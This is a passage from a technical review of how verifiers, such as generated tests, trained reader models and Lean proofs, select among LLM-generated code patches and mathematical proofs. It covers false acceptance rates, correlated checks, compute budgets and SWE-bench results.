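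Iyengar describes a replication of this result, but it instead measures the share of *wrong* programs that pass. On HumanEval, that share rose with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If all right programs pass, about 15% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

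Iyengar also reused Stroebl and colleagues' programs for HumanEval and MBPP, so those results aren't independent evidence. For new evidence, Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs written by three models. Wrong programs by better models again passed the public tests more often.

Verifiers that reason in writing show a similar pattern. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025; not the Zhou and colleagues who worked with Isabelle) tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. The verifiers had more trouble detecting errors by stronger models. Filtering can therefore help a weaker model more, because its errors are easier to catch. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma 2 models, the accuracy gap between the smaller and the larger one shrank by 75.7%, which shows that a good verifier can make up for much of a moderate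 difference in ability. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who compared a weak model's filtered answers with a strong model's unfiltered ones.

### Why a few attempts can be best

If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, drawing more candidates until the check accepts one never lowers the expected result. Stroebl and colleagues also considered wrong answers that do harm, such as a bug that reaches users. They gave a right program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. Computing time carried no penalty. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. If the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

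For a single problem whose p, t and f stay the same, the formula gives no reason to stop after a few attempts. Another draw is worthwhile if pt is greater than the cost times (1 − p)f, and that doesn't change after a rejection. The reason to stop comes from not knowing how hard the problem is. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of problems as easy, with 87% of programs right, and the rest as hard, with 13% right. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. These figures give the following chances for each attempt, assuming the tests rejected all the earlier ones:

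| Attempt | Chance that the problem is hard | Tests accept a right program | Tests accept a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

Most easy problems are solved on the first attempt, so a rejection suggests that the problem is hard. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit from a right one, the third attempt does more harm than good on average. If the harm is twice the benefit, the second attempt does too.

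The limit on accuracy holds mathematically for any check with fixed error rates and some false acceptances. How low the limit is, whether a weak model can match a particular strong one, and how many attempts are best all depend on the models and the tests. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the link between a model's ability and the wrong programs accepted from it came largely from tasks with poor tests. For some models, and for reasons the researchers couldn't explain, false acceptances increased much more slowly with further attempts, so the best number of attempts was higher. Their human-written tests also rejected no correct programs, unlike the model-written tests that a selector usually has to rely on.

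### Adding a second check

Requiring candidates to pass a second check can raise the limit on accuracy if the second check catches errors that the first misses. Suppose 20% of candidates are right, each check accepts 90% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and the checks' errors are independent. The probability that a candidate is right and passes both checks is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, and the probability that it is wrong and passes both is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008. The accuracy of an accepted answer therefore rises from 69% with one check to about 95% with two.

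Now suppose the second check has the same two rates but accepts exactly the wrong candidates that the first one accepted. It removes no wrong candidates and still rejects a tenth of the right ones, so the accuracy falls to 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.08), or about 67%. Between these extremes, the result depends on how many of the first check's false acceptances the second one repeats:

| Share of the first check's false acceptances that the second repeats | Accuracy of an accepted answer |
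|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 95% |
| 30% | 87% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 100% | 67% |

If the second check accepts 90% of the right candidates that passed the first check, it must accept less than 90% of the wrong ones to be useful. If it accepts 90% of both, the share of right candidates stays the same.

A second check's independence from the first can matter more than its own accuracy. If the second check accepts 30% of wrong candidates, independently of the first, 87% of the candidates that pass both checks are correct. If it accepts only 5% of wrong candidates, but the first check accepted all of those too, the figure is 80%.

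Different judges often make the same errors. Iyengar examined verdicts by eight language-model judges on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to MATH-500 and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges changed the accuracy of the selected answer by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra calls raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

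Adding more checks brings diminishing returns, because the wrong answers that survive several checks tend to be ones that such checks can't catch. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates the effect when half the candidates are right and each check accepts all the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks' errors were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be right. If the checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 95.3%, and ten checks raise it only to 98.2%. These results come from a mathematical model tested only on simulated data.

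Errors that no check in the group can catch limit accuracy, however many checks a developer adds. If 20% of all candidates are right and 5% of the wrong ones pass every check, the share of accepted candidates that are right can't exceed 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%. Han advises changing the kind of check, for example by using another model family or source of evidence. Han also shows that when checks reject some right candidates too, accuracy can rise over the first few checks and then fall, as right candidates drop out faster than the remaining wrong ones.

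### Ties and scores

A check that only passes or fails candidates often leaves many of them tied. In the invented pool of 100 from the first section, 30 candidates passed, including 12 wrong ones, and the selector could only choose among the 30 at random. A graded score, such as the number of tests passed or a model's estimated probability that the answer is right, can separate the 30, but it can also put a wrong candidate first.

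Best-of-N selection depends on the accuracy of the highest scores. Suppose 20% of candidates are right, and a verifier gives 9 out of 10 to half of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It also gives 10 out of 10 to 1% of each. When the best score in the pool is 9, the chosen candidate is right 71% of the time. A 10 is rare in a pool of five but almost certain to appear in a pool of 1,000, and only 20% of the candidates with that score are right. A larger pool can therefore make the selection worse. Iyengar proves that, in general, accuracy approaches the share of right candidates among those with the highest possible score as the pool grows.

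Even a score without this fault can lose much of the benefit of having many candidates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) considers a simple model in which quality and score both follow bell curves. In this model, the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring candidate is the gain a perfectly accurate score would give, multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing from 100 candidates gives about the same expected gain as choosing from six with a perfectly accurate score.

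The same scoring method can work well on one task and badly on another. Iyengar selected the candidate with the highest score from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the selected answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

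Turning a score into pass or fail requires a threshold, and the best threshold depends on the number of candidates. In Iyengar's analysis of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, applying a threshold of 0.5 to a single candidate lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and there was no other candidate to return. The best threshold was lenient with two candidates and stricter with four or more. With two or more candidates, picking the one with the highest score did better than any threshold tried.

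### Ways to combine two checks

In the example with independent errors, requiring both checks to pass lowers false acceptances from 10% to 1% but raises false rejections from 10% to 19%. This suits a problem with many correct candidates, or a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. On a problem with only one correct candidate, a 19% chance of rejecting it is a serious drawback.

Another method is to *filter, then rank*. One check removes candidates, and the other scores those that remain. A right candidate that fails the filter is lost, but a low score from the second check only moves a candidate down the list, so the selector still has something to return. A false acceptance happens when the ranking puts a wrong candidate first among the survivors. *T1* (2025) proves, for a simple case where half the answers are right, that rejecting more of the wrong answers improves best-of-N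 selection. The proof assumes that the better filter doesn't reject more right answers.

With *rank, then filter*, the selector scores every candidate, then works down the ranking until one passes the other check. If it can go through the whole list, it returns the same candidate as filtering first, provided that each score depends only on the candidate itself. The order then affects only the amount of computation. Tests usually take little computation, so it makes sense to run them first and save long written analyses for the survivors. When the filter is the step that takes a lot of computation, as with a search for a formal proof, ranking first saves work. But a selector that tries the filter on only, say, the top five candidates will miss a correct one in sixth place, which adds false rejections.

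The selector can also call the second check *only when the first is unsure*. Suppose the first check still accepts 90% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones, but is unsure about 22% of the right candidates and 27% of the wrong ones. It confidently accepts 75% of the right candidates and 3% of the wrong ones. An independent second check with the same rates as before decides the unsure cases:

| Rule | False rejections | False acceptances | Accuracy of an accepted answer | Candidates that need the second check |
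|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 10% | 10% | 69% | None |
| Both must pass | 19% | 1% | 95% | 26% |
| Second check only when the first is unsure | 5% | 6% | 81% | 26% |

The last two rules use the second check equally often, because the first check has to accept a candidate before it makes sense to try another. Using the second check only when the first check's result is borderline rescues correct candidates that the first would have narrowly rejected. It doesn't catch wrong candidates that the first check accepts with high confidence, so it works badly when the first check's high-confidence results are often wrong.

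*VStress* (2026) extends this to a group of verifiers. After each verdict, it estimates the probability that the answer is right and stops if that probability is high or low enough. Otherwise, it calls the verifier expected to add the most information for the resources it uses, given the verdicts so far. If no remaining verifier seems worth calling, it returns no verdict. It therefore makes little use of a verifier whose verdicts usually match those of an earlier one, even if that verifier is accurate.

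### Another candidate or another verification

Every check uses computing time that could have produced another candidate. In the running example, suppose the first check is free, while a second, independent check on a candidate takes as much computing time as generating it. With enough time for ten candidates and no second checks, the selector returns a right answer 66% of the time. Using the same time for five candidates with second checks lowers this to 58%. With four times as much computing time, the selector is right 69% of the time with 40 candidates checked once and 93% with 20 candidates checked twice. Generating more candidates is the better use of computing time until the candidates usually include a right one, after which better checking helps more.

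Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, found a similar pattern when they compared majority voting with written verification. They measured the cost of S solutions with V verifications each as

C = S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a verification relative to a solution. With λ = 2, as in their main experiment, one solution with 32 verifications costs as much as 65 solutions without any.

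Llama-3.1-8B answered 128 MATH problems, and a version of the same model trained as a verifier checked its answers. Verification easily beat voting when both used the same number of solutions, but voting did better when both were limited to the same small amount of computing. Verification needed eight times as much computing to match voting, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. The difference was smaller for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on the 2025 AIME problems, where verification needed four times as much computing to match voting and 16 times as much for a 2.5% improvement.

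Verification was most useful on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. With Llama on the 2024 AIME problems, it was nearly twice as accurate as voting but used 256 times as much computing. A verifier without special training needed up to 16 times as much computing as a specially trained one to reach the same accuracy.

Once the budget is large enough for verification, Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of verifications per solution. In their main experiment, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, where C is the budget, and the best number of verifications per solution grew in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the budget, it would therefore be best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and verify each one about 2.5 times as often.

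These exponents don't apply everywhere. Iyengar adapted the rule to the eight judges and found it within 0.05 points of the best possible division of the budget on MATH-500, but 1.2 points below it on GPQA, where extra verification helped more. The comparison with voting is also of little use for proofs or programs, because their candidates rarely match word for word. Verifiers that use less compute change the balance too. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that verifiers which give a score without writing an analysis are more practical on realistic budgets.

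A developer can estimate p, t and f from a small set of problems with known answers, then use the estimates to choose how many candidates to draw and how often to check them. Iyengar's planner does this while also allowing for shared errors, and it came within 0.8 points of the best available choice in every setting tested. The estimates have to come from the model that will write the candidates, since a check that worked well on a weaker model can miss a stronger model's errors.

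## Combining tests with reasoning to choose among programs

Combining two checks helps most when they accept different wrong candidates. Tests and reading should do so, because test results don't depend on how an agent describes its work, and a model that reads the program can find a fault on an input that no test covers. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest experiment on this question because it compared tests, a reading model and a combination of the two on the same candidate bug fixes.

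### Scoring each patch in two ways

Jain and colleagues tested their coding agent on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The agent was a version of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trained on successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It explores a project, edits files and runs commands until it submits a patch. A single attempt fixed 34.4% of the bugs. When the agent made 26 attempts at each bug, at least one patch was right for 64.4% of them, which is the most that any method of choosing among the patches could achieve.

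The test-based check works as follows:

1. A second trained model, the *testing agent*, explores the project, looks at its existing tests and writes a script of ten tests for the reported bug, covering varied inputs and edge cases. It can run code while it works. The researchers drew seven samples from it for each bug.
2. A computer runs the project's own *regression tests* on every patch. These tests check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Any patch that does worse on them than the best candidate gets a test score of 0.
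3. Each remaining patch gets one point for every generated test it passes.

The other check is a smaller model, which I will call the reader for short.

 It receives the bug report, the patch and the full record of the agent's work: its comments on what it is doing, the commands it ran and their output. Jain and colleagues trained it on 5,700 such records, half of them ending in a right patch. It answers YES or NO, and its score comes from the probabilities of the two words:

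r = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

The reader answers without first writing an analysis, so it isn't a reasoning-based verifier in the full sense. The experiment tests whether running code and reading it complement each other, but not how much a written analysis would add.

The combined score for a patch with test score T is

T + r, if r is among the n highest reader scores for that bug

and the selector discards every other patch. Since T is a whole number and r lies between 0 and 1, one more passed test outweighs any difference in r. The reader therefore has two jobs, drawing up the shortlist and breaking ties. An invented example with five patches, ten tests and n = 3 shows how this works:

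| Patch | Reader's score | Tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 7 | 7.91 |
| B | 0.84 | 8 | 8.84 |
| C | 0.62 | 8 | 8.62 |
| D | 0.30 | 10 | Not on the shortlist |
| E | 0.12 | 8 | Not on the shortlist |

Using the reader alone would give A, using the tests alone would give D, and combining them gives B. In practice the selector applies the regression tests after the shortlist is made, because otherwise every patch on the shortlist could have a test score of 0.

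These are the results with 26 candidates per bug:

| Method | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Reader alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% |

Each check alone achieved a little under a third of the possible improvement over a single attempt, and the combination achieved about 55%. The combination scored 7.3 points higher than the tests alone, a difference of about 36 bugs. Each check alone also stopped improving after fairly few candidates.

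### Why each check fell short alone

Jain and colleagues measured how often generated tests help tell right patches from wrong ones. They say a test *distinguishes* if only right patches pass it or only wrong patches pass it. For most bugs, fewer than 20% of the tests met this definition. The definition is strict, because a single wrong patch that passes can disqualify a test that twenty other wrong patches fail. But it also counts toxic tests, which only wrong patches pass, so the share of helpful tests was even lower.

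Many of the tests passed on the unrepaired program, so they had not reproduced the bug. Many others failed even on the correct fix, mostly because the test itself crashed. For example, most of the tests in a script for a bug in Django's form validation stopped with errors unrelated to the patch. Even a long script can therefore leave many patches tied.

Toxic tests were rare, but for a small share of the bugs they made up as much as 10% of the tests. When few tests distinguish between patches, one or two toxic ones can be enough to rank a wrong patch first.

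The reader's weakness was different. Jain and colleagues retrained it with parts of its input missing:

| What the reader saw | Verdicts that were right | Bugs fixed, 26 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Record without the agent's comments | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch alone | 68.0% | 37.6% |

When it saw only the patch, the reader was only about three points better than taking a single attempt. Jain and colleagues conclude that it relies heavily on the agent's comments, which can mislead it. In one case, the reader accepted a wrong patch for SymPy, the algebra library. The passages it gave the most weight included the agent's statement that the fix worked and a list of achievements, such as handling the edge cases.

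The table only partly supports that conclusion. Removing the comments lowered the score by 1.4 points, while removing the whole record lowered it by 5.2, so most of the record's value came from the commands and their output. Some of that output is real evidence, since the agent runs its own tests as it works. But it can also be misleading, as in the SymPy case, where the agent's script had printed "SUCCESS" for the wrong patch.

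These weaknesses explain why the combination did better. A confident comment can't make a patch pass a test, so the tests can remove patches that the reader rates highly for bad reasons. The reader can distinguish between patches that pass the same number of tests, and its shortlist excludes some wrong patches that toxic tests would have favoured. Gureja and colleagues suspected a similar difference between judges and tests when they filtered training programs.

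### Which parts of the combination mattered

Jain and colleagues also changed the combined method one part at a time:

| Version | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 51.0% |
| No shortlist, so the test scores of all patches count | 49.8% |
| Tests from Agentless, an earlier system, instead of the testing agent | 48.8% |
| Regression tests and reader, with no generated tests | 47.4% |
| Reader alone | 42.9% |

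Adding the project's own regression tests to the reader raised the result by 4.5 points, and adding the generated tests raised it by another 3.6, so more than half of the gain over the reader alone came from tests that already existed. The combination will probably help less on a project without a good test suite.

The testing agent beat Agentless by 2.2 points, or 11 bugs. Agentless writes its tests without exploring the project first, so it can't use the existing tests as examples of a working setup. The shortlist added 1.2 points, or six bugs, which could easily be due to chance.

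More tests were a better use of computing time than more patches. Going from 16 to 21 attempts per bug raised the combined result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while keeping 16 attempts and running the testing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%. A run of the testing agent also usually takes much less computing than an attempt at the bug. The larger gain from testing is what one would expect if ties and uninformative tests were the main obstacle.

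### A stronger reader

The R2E-Gym reader was a small model with little training data, and a better one might make the tests unnecessary. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reader on about 100,000 records from some 170 projects, compared with 5,700 records from about ten. It too answers YES or NO without writing an analysis. They used it to choose among 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified bug by two of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder models, and compared it with earlier readers and tests. The strongest of those came from DeepSWE, a coding agent whose developers had improved on the R2E-Gym checks:

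| Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE reader | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM reader | 62.0% | 74.6% |

The new reader beat the best tests by about seven points with both models and by 4.6 points with a third agent, OpenHands-LM-32B. The tests barely helped the stronger Qwen model, and selecting with the Agentless tests did worse than not selecting.

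Part of the improvement came from reading the whole record. Models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and earlier readers could take in between 32,000 and 76,000 of them. When Shum and colleagues limited their own reader to 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the records from Qwen3-Coder-Max and fixed 67.4% of the bugs, about the same as a single attempt. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score every record and fixed 74.4% of the bugs.

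The amount of training data also mattered. Readers trained on fewer than 5,000 records sometimes got worse at selection as the number of candidates grew. Shum and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar records, which are more likely to appear in a larger pool.

Reading alone was clearly the better single check here, but Shum and colleagues didn't try combining it with tests for selection. Their reader leaves room for a second check, because it scores a randomly chosen wrong record above a randomly chosen right one about 23% of the time on the Qwen3-Coder-Max attempts. Its skill also depends on execution, because the researchers labelled its training records by running tests on the patches.

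#### How much weight the tests should get

The R2E-Gym formula could make the selection worse when the reader is strong and the tests are weak, because one test can override any difference in the reader's scores. Suppose the reader gives patch A 0.9 and patch B 0.6, and these are the true probabilities that the patches are correct. If A fails a generated test that B passes, the formula ranks B higher, with 1.6 to A's 0.9.

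Whether that is the right choice depends on the test. Suppose right patches pass it 60% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time, regardless of the reader's score. The odds that A is right start at 9 to 1, and the failed test multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, which gives 7.2 to 1, or 88%. The odds for B start at 1.5 to 1, and the pass multiplies them by 0.6/0.5, which gives 1.8 to 1, or 64%, so A is still the better choice. If right patches pass the test 95% of the time and wrong ones only 10%, the same calculation gives A 33% and B 93%, so B, the formula's choice, is better.

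A developer could weight tests this way only if the reader's scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the patches scoring 0.9 are right. The SWE-RM scores were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 14 for the DeepSWE reader, so they would suit this calculation better. The developer would also need to estimate how often right and wrong patches pass the generated tests, using bugs with known fixes.

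#### Combining the two in training

Shum and colleagues combined test results with a reader's score, r, as the reward for training a coding agent. A patch that passed the tests earned 1 + r, a patch that failed earned r, and an unfinished attempt earned r − 0.5. As in R2E-Gym, passing patches ranked above failing ones, and the reader's score ranked the patches within each group. The trained agent fixed 54.8% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% after training on test results alone. On four other benchmarks, training with the combined reward beat training with either test results or the reader's score alone, by 1.2 to 2.4 points over the better of the two.

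The choice of reader mattered more in training than in selection. When reading was the only reward, training with the SWE-RM reader produced an agent that solved 20.4% of the tasks on SWE-bench Live. Training with a reader that picked the best patch about as well, but had poorly calibrated scores, produced one that solved only 12.0%. Selection uses only the highest score, while training uses the score of every attempt. These results support the idea that tests and reading provide different information, but they don't measure how well combining them would work for choosing among finished patches.

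#### Evidence from other coding problems

*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports that model-written tests and direct predictions of correctness both struggle on harder coding problems. It also reports that combining generated tests with what it calls implicit verification consistently did better than either method alone. The abstract doesn't give the size of the gain, so the finding supports the direction of the R2E-Gym result but not its scale.

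In the same paper, tests written one after another, with the earlier ones in view, were more accurate and more varied than tests written independently. Writing tests this way could help with the R2E-Gym problem, where none of the tests distinguish between the programs, since tests written independently are likely to repeat the same obvious cases.

### Reading fewer records

Combined checks can take more computing than writing the candidates. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026; not the Han who modelled chains of correlated checks) measured this for DeepSWE with 16 candidates per bug. Writing the candidates took about 850,000 tokens per bug. Checking them took over a million, of which the reader used about 827,000.

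The DeepSWE procedure resembles the R2E-Gym one. The reader scores all 16 records and keeps the best eight, regression tests and generated tests narrow these down, and the reader's scores decide among the survivors. Han and colleagues replaced the first reading with a filter that uses the coding agent's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The agent has already computed these while writing its attempts, so the filter needs no extra tokens:

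1. At each step of an attempt, the system averages the hidden states separately for the agent's reasoning, its commands and edits, and the output it received.
2. It compares each average with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts at other projects. The margin is the distance to the nearest failure minus the distance to the nearest success, so a positive margin means that the attempt looks more like a success.
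3. It averages the margins over the whole attempt, giving later steps more weight, and ranks the 16 attempts once for each kind of text. Each attempt keeps the worst of its three ranks.
4. It averages this with a rank from a simple scoring formula trained on the same kind of data, and keeps the top eight attempts.

The tests then run on these eight, and the reader scores only the patches still in contention at the end. In each cell, the first figure is for the original procedure and the second is for LatentSift:

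| Coding agent | Bugs fixed | Verification tokens per bug |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 59.3%, 60.1% | 1,035,000, 392,000 |
| R2E-Gym | 46.6%, 47.7% | 600,000, 305,000 |
| CWM, another open coding model | 54.2%, 54.2% | 930,000, 467,000 |

The filter cut the tokens used for verification by 49% to 62% with no visible loss of accuracy. The gains of four and six bugs out of 500 are too small to be good evidence that the filter selects better than the reader. With a smaller version of the R2E-Gym agent, accuracy stayed within a third of a point of the original procedure's.

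Discarding half the candidates at random usually leaves at least one right patch. Among the bugs for which at least one DeepSWE patch was right, LatentSift kept a right patch 97.7% of the time, the reader 97.4% and a random choice 93.2%. If four of the 16 patches are right, a random half will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only one is right, the chance is 50%, so a good filter matters most on hard bugs, where few patches are right.

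Han and colleagues also tried keeping the eight attempts with the fewest steps. With the R2E-Gym agent, this rule fixed 47.6% of the bugs, almost exactly as many as LatentSift. With DeepSWE, it fixed 58.4%, 1.7 points less than LatentSift. Developers who use a commercial model usually can't see its hidden states, so they can't use LatentSift, but a rule based on length might still save much of the reading.

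A better reader can also justify using more tokens. When Han and colleagues used the DeepSWE reader throughout on the R2E-Gym agent's patches, the combined method fixed 49.7% of the bugs. That was two percentage points more than with LatentSift and the original reader, but it took nearly twice as many tokens. The choice of reader made less difference on the other two agents' patches.

When Han and colleagues reran the original R2E-Gym combination with 16 candidates, it fixed 46.6% of the bugs, while Jain and colleagues had reported 49.4%. Han and colleagues generated new attempts and used only one set of tests per bug, which may account for the difference. The difference also gives a sense of how much these results can vary between runs.

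### Checking an action before it runs

Another way to save computing is to check an agent's actions as it works, before a bad step leads to a long and useless attempt. In *SWE-Verifier*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small 4-billion-parameter model to score each action that a coding agent proposes. If the score is above a threshold, the agent carries out the action. If not, the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model picks the best one. The small model doesn't run tests of its own. The most accurate version uses a form of written reasoning, in which it writes down criteria for judging the action before giving a score.

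The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified for the agent MiniMax-M2.7. Costs are relative to an ordinary single attempt:

| Method | Bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Small verifier, 3.4% of steps checked | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Untrained small model, every step checked | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 itself, every step checked | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Three full attempts, MiniMax-M2.7 picks one | 75.9% | 3.50 |
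| Three full attempts, perfect selection | 82.2% | 3.00 |

Checking a few steps did at least as well as checking all of them, at less than half the cost. The gain of 1.7 points over a single attempt is not much larger than the variation between runs. Zou and colleagues also chose the threshold using 202 of the same 500 bugs. But the verifier also improved a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 72.6% to 74.3% without new tuning. The cost figures leave out running the small model, so the true increase in cost is somewhat higher than 9%.

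Checking more steps sometimes led to fewer fixes. With one version of the verifier, the agent fixed 72.3% of the 202 bugs when 0.5% of the steps were checked, but 67.2% when every step was checked, which was below the 68.5% it fixed with no checking. Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier had learned from clearly different actions, while the alternatives from a single agent often differ only slightly. In an earlier trial, checking worked best in the closing phase of an attempt. Checking there covered 4% of the steps and led to fixes for 76.6% of the bugs, compared with 75.0% when every fifth step was checked.

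This method doesn't replace selection among finished patches. Always choosing the best of three patches would have raised the share of bugs fixed by 6.7 points over a single attempt, but MiniMax-M2.7 raised it by only 0.4 when judging its own patches. A model that only reads the patches, without being trained to judge them, evidently misses most of the possible improvement, even when the agent is strong. Zou and colleagues didn't test whether running generated tests on the three patches would have recovered more of it.

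### When both checks are worth running

Combining the reader with tests helped most clearly in R2E-Gym, where the two were about equally accurate alone but made different mistakes. The pool of candidates was large and often contained a correct patch that neither check could find by itself. The projects also had regression tests, which accounted for over half of the improvement over the reader alone. These tests don't need a model to write them, so it makes sense to run them wherever they exist, even with a strong reader.

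Generated tests add less when the reader is good and most of the tests don't distinguish between the candidate programs. In the SWE-RM experiment, a reader that was trained on many records and could take in the whole attempt did well alone, while choosing by the available tests was barely better than making a single attempt. A developer in that position could reasonably start with the reader and add generated tests only if they help on bugs with known fixes. The MiniMax-M2.7 result suggests that this advice doesn't extend to an untrained judge. Complete tests would also be enough on their own, but they seldom exist for a new bug.

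Nearly all of these selection figures come from SWE-bench Verified, whose own tests reject some correct fixes. This affects every method that chooses from the same patches, so comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the percentages themselves. But it may not affect every method equally. A model that judges patches by reading them could favour those that resemble an original fix it memorized in training, which would raise its score. Memorization would help generated tests less. The bugs are also all in Python projects with established test suites, so the relative value of tests and reading could be quite different for new software or other languages.

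## Combining formal proof with reasoning to judge mathematics

A proof in ordinary language has no test suite, but Lean can serve a similar purpose if a model translates the proof's claims into Lean statements. FANS and BASE did this for final answers. Judging a whole proof is harder because a prover may reach the conclusion by a different route and leave the written argument unchecked, as in the example of cancelling the sixes in 16/64. The methods below therefore use Lean for a narrower task and leave the rest to a model that reads the proof.

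### Checking one inference at a time

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, built a verifier that looks for the first wrong step in a proof. It receives a problem and a proof in numbered steps, and returns either "correct" or the number of the first step that breaks the proof. In one of their examples, a proof about a quadratic function reaches the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concludes that a = 4/3. The procedure is as follows:

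1. A language model splits each numbered step into single inferences. Its instructions forbid it to correct any mistakes.
2. The model arranges the inferences in a tree, recording at each point what the proof has established and what it still has to show. A split into odd and even cases, for instance, creates two branches with different assumptions.
3. The model gives each inference a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system takes the earliest inference that scores above 0.6, together with up to six that come before it.
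4. For each of these, the system writes out an explicit claim with everything it depends on. In the example, the claim is that if 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, then a = 4/3.
5. If the claim is pure arithmetic, SymPy checks it. Otherwise a model writes a Lean statement, and a separate call scores how faithful the statement is to the claim. If the score is too low, the model revises the statement.
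6. A prover has ten minutes to prove the claim, if it looks right, or its negation, if it looks wrong. The result is "passed", "refuted" or "inconclusive".
7. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a language model weighs all the results and gives the verdict.

In the example, the prover established the negation. This is a shortened version of the statement, with a proof:

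```lean
theorem not_four_thirds (a b : ℝ) (h1 : 12 * a - 2 * b = 20)
    (h2 : 9 * a + b = 14) : ¬ (a = 4 / 3) := by
  intro h
  linarith
```

The paper's explanation of this example mistakenly gives 4/5 as the correct value of a, but the two equations give 8/5. The Lean proof is unaffected, because it shows only that a is not 4/3.

Splitting the proof in the first step keeps the prover close to the written argument. If a proof goes from A to B and then from B to C, the system can test each inference separately instead of testing only whether C follows from A. Block Verification also splits proofs into small parts, but a language model judges every part.

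Mistakes can enter when a proof is split, before Lean is used. Two experts examined 50 of the split proofs and found that 43 kept the original proof's first error, or stayed correct if the original was correct. In a separate check, the system used the suspicion scores to find the first error in 23 of 25 wrong proofs.

### Scoring the translation

The faithfulness score decides whether the system may use a result from Lean:

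S = √(P × C) × H

P measures how well the Lean statement preserves the claim's premises. The scoring model lists the premises, gives each a mark from 0 (missing or contradicted) to 1 (fully preserved), and takes the average. C is the same kind of average for the conclusion. H is the average of five marks for the statement as a whole, which cover whether it:

- expresses the same inference;
- concerns the same mathematical objects;
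- keeps the direction of the implication;
- keeps assumptions as assumptions and conclusions as conclusions;
- has real content, unlike a vacuous statement.

Multiplying P by C means that a good conclusion can't make up for losing all the premises. If either value is 0, the score is 0, whereas an ordinary average of 0 and 1 would be 0.5.

One example is the claim that if x > 0 and x² = 9, then x = 3. A Lean version that omits x > 0 keeps one of the two premises, so P is 0.5. The conclusion is intact, so C is 1. If H is 0.95, the score is √0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.67. The omission is serious because it makes the Lean version false, with x = −3 as a counterexample. A prover could refute that version, and the system would then mark a correct step as wrong.

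A mark of 0 on one of the five aspects lowers H by only 0.2, so a statement with its implication reversed might still pass on its score alone. Wang and colleagues therefore also require that the direction, the roles and the conclusion each pass.

A language model assigns all these marks, and it is lenient. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found 115 faithful and 20 unfaithful. The filter accepted 105 of the faithful statements and 13 of the unfaithful ones, so about 89% of the statements that passed were faithful, compared with 85% of all 135. Some of the 13 had extra assumptions or a weaker conclusion, and others were trivial or vacuous.

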